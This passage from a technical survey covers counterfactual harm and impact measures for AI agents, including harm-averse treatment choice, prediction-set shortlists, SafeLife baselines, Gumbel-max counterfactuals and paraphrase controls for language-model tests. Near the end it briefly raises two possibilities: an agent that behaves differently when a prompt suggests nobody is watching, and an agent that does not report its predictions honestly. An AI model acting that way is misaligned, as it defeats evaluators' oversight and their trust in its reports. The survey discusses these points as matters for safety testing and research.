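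Avoiding harm can also lead to more deaths. Suppose that only 15% of patients are allergic to treatment 2, so that 85% survive it and the expected harm is 0.075. With $\lambda = 1$, treatment 2 scores 0.85 − 0.075 = 0.775, compared with 0.8 for treatment 1. The harm-averse agent therefore chooses treatment 1, even though five more patients in every 100 die under it. Someone who thinks that killing is worse than letting die may accept this, but someone who cares only about survival will see it as a mistake. The theorem about factual objectives will not persuade them otherwise, because it assumes that harm matters in its own right.

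Data can limit the harm even when they don't determine it, which partly answers the objection about evidence. Anyone a treatment harms must be among the 20% who die with it, so the harm of either treatment lies between 0 and 0.2. These limits are the same for both treatments, so trial results alone still give no reason to prefer one.

Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl have argued that trial results become more informative in combination with records of what happened when patients chose for themselves. The treatments can illustrate this. Suppose that the records for treatment 2 show the following:

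1. When patients were free to choose, 80% took the treatment, and all of them lived. Of the 20% who refused it, half lived.
2. In the trial, 80% of those assigned to the treatment survived. The 80% who would take it by choice already account for all these survivors, so everyone who would refuse it must die if they receive it.
3. Half of those who refused, or 10% of all patients, lived without the treatment and would have died with it. Nobody who took it by choice died, so it harmed none of them. The harm is exactly 0.1.

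Now suppose the records for treatment 1 show that the 80% of people who took it all lived and the 20% who did not all died. Nobody died with the treatment and nobody lived without it, so it could not have harmed anyone, and its harm is exactly 0. The two treatments had identical trial results, but we can tell them apart using the records.

These numbers are unusually convenient, and real records would normally give a range rather than an exact figure. The reasoning also assumes that the patients in the records and the trial come from the same population and respond to the treatments in the same way. So the reply shows that individual harm is sometimes knowable, but not that an agent will usually have the data to know it.

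### Systems that keep harm below a limit

#### A shortlist for an expert

*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) studies systems that help an expert classify something, such as a skin condition in a photograph. The system gives the expert a shortlist of possible answers, and the expert must choose from it. This can make experts more accurate on average, but a shortlist that omits the right answer harms anyone whose expert would have found that answer without the system.

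Straitouri and colleagues define harm as a case where an expert answers correctly without the system but would have answered incorrectly with it. This reverses the usual comparison, because the outcome without the system is the one that actually happens. The definition lets designers estimate harm before they deploy anything, if they make an assumption about how the system's shortlists affect experts.

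The stronger of the two assumptions is that an expert who picks the right answer from a list would still pick it if any of the wrong answers were removed. Under this assumption, a shortlist causes harm exactly when it omits the right answer and the expert would have answered correctly without it. Designers can count these cases, but no experiment can check the assumption, because it concerns what the same expert would have done with a different list.

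The weaker assumption, which an experiment can check, is that removing wrong answers does not make experts less accurate on average. It gives only a range for the harm, with the count above as the lower limit. The upper limit adds every case in which the expert is wrong alone and the shortlist includes the right answer. When the shortlist includes the right answer, experts who use it make no more mistakes than they would alone, but some of those mistakes may fall on cases they would otherwise have got right.

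The range can be very wide. In one of the experiments, simulated experts working alone were right about 77% of the time. If a system's shortlists nearly always include the right answer, the upper limit is close to 23%, even if the system harms hardly anyone.

Given either assumption and a sample of experts' unaided answers, the method finds shortlists that keep the average harm below a chosen limit. Straitouri and colleagues tested it on noisy photographs with 16 possible labels, using 32,431 answers from 145 people working alone and 194,407 answers from 2,751 people with shortlists. Under the stronger assumption, every system that shortened the list caused some harm, and there was a trade-off between accuracy and avoiding harm. The most accurate shortlists exceeded a harm limit of 1%. The method usually kept harm within the chosen limit, but it also rejected some acceptable shortlists.

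#### Crashes that were coming anyway

In reinforcement learning, designers often give an agent safety constraints and raise the penalty for violating them until the agent stops. This fails if the agent sometimes starts in a situation where it cannot avoid a violation, such as when a vehicle is already moving too fast to stop before a wall. The penalty then keeps growing and disrupts training.

Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker (2024), in *Do No Harm*, penalise only the violations that the agent causes. They compare the agent with a default policy, which for a vehicle means braking as hard as possible. Let $G_\pi$ be the severity of the worst violation that follows under the agent's policy, and $G_\mu$ the severity under the default policy from the same state. Leaving aside discounting, the harm is

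$$\max\{0,\; G_\pi - \max(0, G_\mu)\}$$

If braking would still lead to a collision of severity 3 and the agent has one of severity 5, the harm is 2. If the agent's collision is no worse than 3, the harm is zero. Negative values of $G_\mu$ mean that the default policy stays safe by some margin. The formula treats them as zero, so the agent doesn't have to keep the same margin.

The default policy faces the same random events as the agent did, such as a slippery patch of road. Vaskov and colleagues also tried comparing averages over those events, which lets an agent offset harm on icy roads by doing well on dry ones.

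The constraints were tested in two simulations. In one, a rover had to drive round a U-shaped track with uncertain friction, and in the other, a lorry had to park its trailer. Many vehicles started in situations where the default policy could not avoid a violation, and the success rates below exclude them.

| What the designer limits | Rover succeeds | Rover does harm | Lorry succeeds | Lorry does harm |
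|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of all violations | 92% | 10% | 90% | 18% |
| Probability of any violation | 96% | 5% | 91% | 16% |
| Average severity compared with the default | 97% | 5% | 90% | 14% |
| Severity of harm | 96% | 5% | 93% | 11% |
| Probability of harm | 99% | 2% | 93% | 17% |

(For the constraints in the first two rows, training used only starts that the designers considered safe.)

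The best results came from limiting the probability of harm in the rover simulation and the severity of harm in the lorry simulation. Vaskov and colleagues explain that a lorry does no harm only if it brakes exactly as hard as the default policy, and their learning algorithm rarely tries that action. Limiting the probability of harm therefore gives the algorithm little to learn from. The extra calculations lengthened training by 5% for the rover and 25% for the lorry.

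These experiments avoid the problem of unknowable counterfactuals because a simulator, unlike a real road, can replay the same random events. The designers also wrote simple default policies by hand. In the parking task, the default policy never swerves, so it crashes in some situations where a better driver would not, and the constraint then allows the agent to crash in those situations too.

### What an agent believes about harm

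People who oversee an agent may want to know how much harm it expects its actions to cause. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that they cannot learn this from the agent's behaviour alone, because many different internal models of the world fit the same behaviour. This holds even if they assume that the agent chooses what is best according to an internal causal model, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the environment where people have observed it.

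Suppose that an agent chooses between two treatments, which succeed for 40% and 60% of patients, and that it has learned these rates correctly. Patients then start taking another drug that changes their blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that both fit everything the agent has done and observed so far, so an observer cannot tell which one the agent uses. In one model, the success rates among patients who take the new drug are 20% and 80%, so the agent would stay with the second treatment. In the other, they are 80% and 40%, so it would switch to the first.

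Behaviour provides some information. Across the models that fit the observations in this example, the second treatment's advantage in success rate ranges from −40 to +80 percentage points, compared with −100 to +100 without observations. In other cases the range is narrow enough to rule out some of the agent's possible choices.

An agent's behaviour also may not reveal its beliefs about harm. An agent that maximises survival and has learned only the trial results for treatment 2 may believe that the treatment kills 20% of patients who would have lived, or that it kills none. It would give the treatment equally often in either case. To find out which it believes, its overseers would have to examine or design its causal model, and Bellot and colleagues see their results as an argument for doing so.

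## Working out what would have happened

After defining a baseline, designers still need a way to work out what the baseline future contains. In the grid-world experiments this took almost no effort. The program that runs the world copies the current state, applies a noop to the copy and reads the result. This works because the copy is exact, the program contains every rule of the world, reruns take almost no compute, and any randomness comes from draws the program can repeat. None of these conditions holds for a robot in a real kitchen.

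### Two runs without an agent

Randomness complicates the baseline even in a simulator. SafeLife, the test world based on the Game of Life, has cells called spawners that create living neighbours at random at every step, and the resulting patterns can spread a long way. If the designers run a level with a spawner twice, with no agent in it, they get two different boards. If they compared the agent's board with a single baseline run, they would attribute such differences to the agent.

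*SafeLife 1.0* therefore compares distributions of boards. To score an episode that ended after $t$ steps, the program does the following:

1. It copies the starting board, runs it for $t$ steps without the agent, and then saves the next 1,000 boards.
2. It takes the board on which the agent finished, lets it run on, and saves 1,000 boards from there too.
3. For each square and each type of cell, it calculates the share of the 1,000 boards in which that square holds that type.
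4. It compares the two sets of shares by their earth-mover distance. This treats the shares as heaps of earth and finds the least work needed to turn one set of heaps into the other.

Moving one unit of earth by $x$ squares adds $\tanh(x/5)$ to the score, and creating or removing a unit adds 1. An agent therefore scores 0.20 for permanently shifting a green cell by one square, 0.76 for shifting it by five squares, and 1 for destroying it.

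The method takes 1,000 samples from one long run instead of doing 1,000 separate runs. This assumes that a board left alone keeps passing through all its typical states, which is roughly true in SafeLife, where patterns soon settle, repeat or keep changing. The assumption fails for a room where a draught might break a vase. If the vase breaks early in the run, it is broken in all 1,000 samples, and if no draught comes, it is whole in all of them. The designer would need many separate runs to account for irreversible accidents.

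Even after averaging, two runs without an agent differ by roughly 10% of the average number of randomly changing cells. The gap shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so reducing it to 1% would take about 100,000 boards instead of 1,000. The standard method already adds 3,000 simulation steps to a 1,000-step episode, which is practical when done once, at the end. Calculating an impact penalty after every action would take a new 1,000-step run each time, or about a million steps per episode.

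SafeLife uses this measure only for testing. It argues that an agent trained on the measure would learn to pass the test without learning to avoid side effects in general. For training, it tried a simple penalty with the starting state as its baseline, which encouraged agents to destroy the spawners instead of letting them make new patterns.

### One table of probabilities, three answers

Comparing distributions shows what effects an agent's actions tend to have. To find out what effect an action had on a particular occasion, the designer has to keep the chance events as they were, like the draught in the model of the vase. But records of the world show only how often each outcome follows each action, not how chance determines the outcome. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, demonstrate that the way chance determines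 the outcome can change the answer completely.

Suppose a trolley in a corridor can end up in one of four places. The percentages below come from an abstract example by Oberst and Sontag.

| Where the trolley ends up | If the robot pushes it | If the robot does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| By the table | 25% | 0% |
| By the door | 25% | 25% |
| By the window | 30% | 25% |
| Down the stairs | 20% | 50% |

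The robot pushes the trolley, which ends up by the door. One way to model chance is to draw a number between 0 and 1 and divide that range among the four places in proportion to their probabilities. If the places are in the same order as in the table, a push sends the trolley to the door when the number is between 0.25 and 0.5. Without a push, the door has the range from 0 to 0.25 and the window has 0.25 to 0.5, so the same number would have put the trolley by the window.

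Now suppose the stairs come before the window. The door still has the range from 0.25 to 0.5 after a push, but without a push the stairs have the range from 0.25 to 0.75, so a trolley that was pushed and went to the door would otherwise have gone down the stairs. The robot therefore prevented an accident in this model, whereas in the earlier one it only moved the trolley from the window to the door. Both models match every percentage in the table, so we can't tell them apart however many trials we run.

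Oberst and Sontag find the first answer odd. Doing nothing leaves the door as likely as before and makes the window less likely, so nothing seems to explain why the trolley would switch from the door to the window. They propose a condition called counterfactual stability, under which an outcome can change from $i$ to $j$ only if the new action multiplies the probability of $j$ by a larger factor than the probability of $i$. Here the factors are 1 for the door, 0.83 for the window and 2.5 for the stairs, so only the stairs could replace the door.

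Their Gumbel-max model always meets this condition. It gives each possible next state $s$ a random bonus $g_s$, and the state with the highest total occurs:

$$s_{t+1} = \arg\max_s \left\{\log p(s \mid s_t, a_t) + g_s\right\}$$

Each bonus is $-\log(-\log u)$, where $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1. Bonuses of this form follow the Gumbel distribution and reproduce the transition probabilities exactly. To answer a counterfactual question, one keeps only the sets of bonuses that would have produced the real outcome, changes the action and finds which state scores highest.

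The trolley ends up by the door in both cases only if the door wins both with a push and without one. Relative to the door, the four places have probabilities 1, 1, 1.2 and 0.8 with a push, and 0, 1, 1 and 2 without. The larger figures for each place add up to 1 + 1 + 1.2 + 2 = 5.2, so the door wins both times with probability 1/5.2. The door wins with a push in a quarter of cases, so the probability that the trolley would have ended up there without the push is (1/5.2) ÷ (1/4), or 77%. Otherwise it would have gone down the stairs. This third answer suggests that the push probably made no difference.

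The Gumbel-max model is a convention, and data cannot confirm it. Oberst and Sontag know of no other model that meets their condition and can reproduce any set of probabilities, but they have not proved that none exists. The condition can also make a model miss harm. When there are only two outcomes, it implies that a treatment which raises the survival rate never kills anyone who would have lived without it. In the example from Richens and colleagues, treatment 2 kills some allergic patients who would have lived without it, but a Gumbel-max model that left out the allergy would calculate the harm as zero.

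Errors in a model also lead to errors in the counterfactuals computed from it. Oberst and Sontag simulated 1,000 patients with sepsis, whose doctors followed a nearly optimal policy. They then trained a new policy on the records without the data on blood glucose and diabetes. Standard evaluation methods rated the new policy above the doctors', although it was much worse, and the counterfactual method overrated it just as much. But the counterfactual method helped expose the problem by picking out the patients, about 10% of the total, who had died but would supposedly have lived under the new policy. The full record of one such patient showed that the new policy would have stopped treatment while glucose was dangerously low.

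### When the record stops mattering

Under the inaction baseline, the imagined world starts at the same point as the real one and may then run for hundreds of steps. Kazemi, Lally and colleagues (2024) found in *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes* that, in a Gumbel-max model, the record of what really happened can lose all influence on the imagined world.

Suppose at time $t$ the real world is in state $s_t$ and the agent takes action $a_t$, while the imagined world is in state $s'_t$ with action $a'_t$. If no next state is possible in both worlds, the counterfactual probabilities of the next imagined state equal the ordinary transition probabilities, because the real outcome is evidence only about the bonuses of states that could have come next in the real world. For example, if the imagined trolley has gone down the stairs and can now roll only into the lobby or the street,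 what happens to the real trolley in the corridor has no bearing on where the imagined one goes.

This results partly from the convention. A gust of wind might push trolleys on both floors, but the Gumbel-max model draws a separate bonus for every state at every step, so it cannot represent the gust unless the designer includes wind in the state. Without such a shared cause, the calculation becomes a forecast with new random draws, and the earlier problem with the draught returns. The stepwise baseline is less exposed to this problem because it branches from the real state at every step.

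Kazemi and colleagues wanted to find out how someone could have acted better in a given case, so they considered only alternatives tied to what actually happened. They require the real and imagined worlds to share a possible next state at least once every $k$ steps. A larger $k$ leaves more room for improvement but lets the alternative move further from the real events.

In one test, an agent on a 4 × 4 grid fell into a dangerous square at step 3. With $k$ up to 6, every permitted alternative ended in the same square. With $k = 7$, the agent could reach the goal and get the highest possible value. In another test, a disease spread from one infected person to a group of nine over seven steps in which nobody intervened. With no limit on $k$, the best alternative was to vaccinate the infected person at once, which ends the epidemic in this model. This is good advice, but it does not depend on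 the record.

A designer who needs a baseline can't choose among alternatives in this way, because the baseline policy is fixed and the designer has to follow it through whatever states it reaches. The test for shared next states can still show when a baseline has become a forecast, if the designer knows the transition probabilities.

### Replaying a language model

Part of working out what would have happened is easier for language-model agents. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, picking each at random according to calculated probabilities. One way to do this is the Gumbel-max method, which adds a random bonus to the logarithm of each possible token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. A developer who saves these bonuses can change the prompt and run the model again with the same ones, without having to guess how chance affects the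 choice of tokens.

The result can still be misleading, as *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, June 2025) points out. In its example, an agent in a text game meets a bear. It can face the bear (option 1), hide (option 2) or run away (option 3), and it picks option 2. The question is what it would have done if it had met a lion in the jungle instead, where option 2 is to face the lion and the other two options are cautious. Reusing the bonuses makes the token "2" more likely, so the agent that hid from a bear appears likely to confront a lion.

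To fix this, they compare what actions mean in context. They add a variable $Y$ to the causal model to represent this meaning, which here is whether the action is cautious or brave.

1. From the observed action, infer the background factors behind its meaning.
2. Use them to predict the meaning of the agent's action in the imagined situation.
3. Choose among the actions there according to how well each fits that meaning and how likely the model was to take it anyway.

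Suppose that the model facing the lion would ordinarily pick the three options with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and that the second step gives a 90% chance of caution. The two cautious options then get 0.45 each, and the probability of facing the lion falls from 0.4 to 0.1.

The method needs only samples of the model's output, not access to its internals. Pona and colleagues prove that averaging the method's answers over all possible background factors gives back the model's ordinary behaviour in the imagined situation. They tested it on short biographies, Reddit comments and a text game about social decisions, and report that it preserved the meaning of the original action better than reusing the bonuses for tokens, as they designed it to do. The answer depends on which meanings are tracked, and an expert or another language model has to choose them. If $Y$ recorded whether the agent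 moved instead of whether it was brave, hiding from the bear would predict something different about the lion.

### Inferring a hidden number

A language-model agent that estimates its own impact has to do the counterfactual reasoning itself. *Executable Counterfactuals* (Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues, October 2025) tests this kind of reasoning with short computer programs. Each program takes a visible input $x$ and uses at least one hidden number $r$. The model is given the code, the input and the output, and must work out what the output would have been for a different $x$ with the same $r$.

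One of their programs draws $r$ between 2 and 8. If $x$ is above 15, it returns $x + r$ when $r$ is below 5 and $x \cdot r$ otherwise. If $x$ is 15 or less, it returns $r - x$. Suppose $x$ was 20 and the output was 24. Multiplying would have given at least 100, so the program must have added, and $r$ is 4. If $x$ had been 10, the output would have been $4 - 10 = -6$. For comparison, an interventional version of each question gives the value of $r$, so the model only has to run the program.

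Accuracy fell by 25–40% from interventional to counterfactual questions, even for strong models of the time such as o4-mini and Claude-4-Sonnet. The table gives the percentage of counterfactual questions that each model answered completely correctly, which meant finding every valid answer when a question had several.

| Model | Short programs | Longer programs | Three hidden numbers | Programs with "while" loops |
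|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 76.2 | 90.2 | 42.3 | 74.4 |
| Claude-4-Sonnet | 60.6 | 59.0 | 58.8 | 46.9 |
| GPT-4o | 25.6 | 32.9 | 41.7 | 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.9 | 28.2 | 17.9 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on worked solutions | 59.0 | 41.7 | 23.3 | 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained by reinforcement learning | 67.8 | 58.3 | 36.3 | 8.1 |

The models usually went wrong when inferring the hidden number. Some tried every possible value, some assumed one, and others got lost in unnecessary distinctions between cases. Vashishtha and colleagues trained the small Qwen model only on short programs. Having it imitate a stronger model's solutions helped with similar programs but not with loops. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded only correct answers, improved results in every test category and carried over to math word problems.

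Newer models have replaced all of these, so the scores are weak evidence of what current systems can do. The test's design is still useful because it separates inferring the background from predicting what follows. But the test is much easier than predicting real-world outcomes, since the model can read the exact equations in the code.

### A network and its simpler twin

An agent that controls equipment adds another difficulty, because its developer can save the random numbers the agent used but not the randomness in its environment. Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone studied this in *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (January 2026), using an agent that configures a mobile-phone base station. The operator describes in words what the network should do. The agent, based on Llama 3 8B-Instruct, chooses settings such as the number of users and the traffic load, then reports how the network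 performed. The operator may ask what the agent would have reported if the request had been different.

The method replays the agent with the new request and the saved random numbers to find the settings it would have chosen. A neural network trained on many simulated runs estimates the real network's hidden conditions from its measured performance. A simulator then runs the new settings under those conditions, and the agent writes a new report.

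Farzaneh and colleagues compared this with two methods that don't use the record. Both run the new request from scratch, one on the network and the other in the simulator. The errors are averages over 100 test cases, and the last column shows how often GPT-4 judged a method's report closest to the true one.

| Method | Error in data rate | Error in delay | Closest report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infer the conditions, then simulate | 0.15 | 0.35 | 92 |
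| Fresh run on the network | 0.28 | 0.52 | 8 |
| Fresh run in the simulator | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0 |

A simplified simulator that used the record did better than a new run on the network itself. This supports holding the background fixed, because a new run follows the network's actual behavior but with different chance events.

The "real" network, however, was also a simulation, with more detailed physics than its twin. Farzaneh and colleagues could therefore find the true counterfactual by running it again with the same random seed, which nobody can do with a live network. Their second method produces a set of candidate reports, and it guarantees with high confidence that the sets contain an acceptable report at a chosen rate. This method also relied on the reruns, because they calibrated it on 150 cases in which they knew the true counterfactual. An operator with a live network would have to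 calibrate on simulated cases and hope the guarantee carried over.

### Paraphrases as a control

Developers also test language models with counterfactual comparisons. They change one detail in a prompt, such as a patient's gender, and attribute any change in the answer to that detail. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy et al., May 2026) showed that this attribution can be wrong for much the same reason as in SafeLife, where two boards differ even if no agent has touched either.

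Swapping the patient's gender in 919 medical questions changed DeepSeek-R1's answer in 14.9% of cases. Paraphrasing one sentence without changing the gender changed the answer in 14.1%, a statistically indistinguishable rate. Any edit to a prompt changes its wording as well as the detail of interest, and the model reacts to both.

Yang and colleagues compare each edit with a paraphrase that changes about the same share of the tokens, because paraphrases that change more tokens also change more answers. On one question, the rate of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% as the share of changed tokens rose from 5% to 60%.

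Yang and colleagues then repeated an earlier study, which had concluded that medical language models are sensitive to patients' gender and style of writing. They ran 120 tests, covering two Llama 3.1 models, four kinds of edit, three questions about treatment and five statistical measures. Only 5 tests showed an effect larger than that of a paraphrase, and all 5 involved the smaller model and more colourful language. Running the same prompt repeatedly to measure a model's random variation is not a sufficient control. Of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 had effects beyond that variation, but 12 of these effects disappeared when Yang and colleagues compared them with paraphrases.

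The stricter test can still find real effects. When Qwen3-32B classified 4,472 biographies as those of professors or nurses, changing a man's biography to a woman's made "professor" less likely. The shift was clear but small, and it rarely changed the final answer. Gender swaps changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrases did.

A result below the threshold doesn't prove that a model ignores the detail. The medical experiment used only 100 patient descriptions, and some paraphrases may have altered the meaning, which would make the test too strict. But the same control would be useful in safety tests. If an evaluator changes a prompt to suggest that nobody is watching and the agent behaves differently, the evaluator needs to know how much the agent's behaviour changes when the prompt is merely reworded.

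### What a capable agent must have learned

Designers might hope that they won't have to teach a sufficiently capable agent to work out what would have happened. Some theorems support part of this hope. In 2024, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that an agent that stays close to optimal under a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. In 2025, Richens and colleagues proved that an agent that can reliably achieve a wide range of many-step goals must have learned to predict the effects of its actions, and that an observer can recover these predictions from the agent's choices.

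This is compatible with Bellot and colleagues' finding that an agent's behaviour may not be enough to determine its model of the world. Their observers see the agent only in a familiar environment, whereas in the 2025 theorem the observer can give the agent many different goals.

The theorems are encouraging for impact penalties because an agent that can predict the effect of each of its actions can also predict the effect of a noop, and a stepwise baseline with inaction rollouts needs little more than that. But the theorems don't guarantee that the agent understands parts of the world that are irrelevant to its goals, where side effects often occur. They also don't guarantee that the agent will report its predictions honestly or use them to limit its impact.

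They also do not extend to counterfactuals about a particular occasion. An agent that knew every percentage in the trolley table could choose the best action for any goal about where the trolley ends up. It would make the same choices whether the trolley by the door would otherwise have stood by the window or gone down the stairs, so it would never need to know which to succeed.
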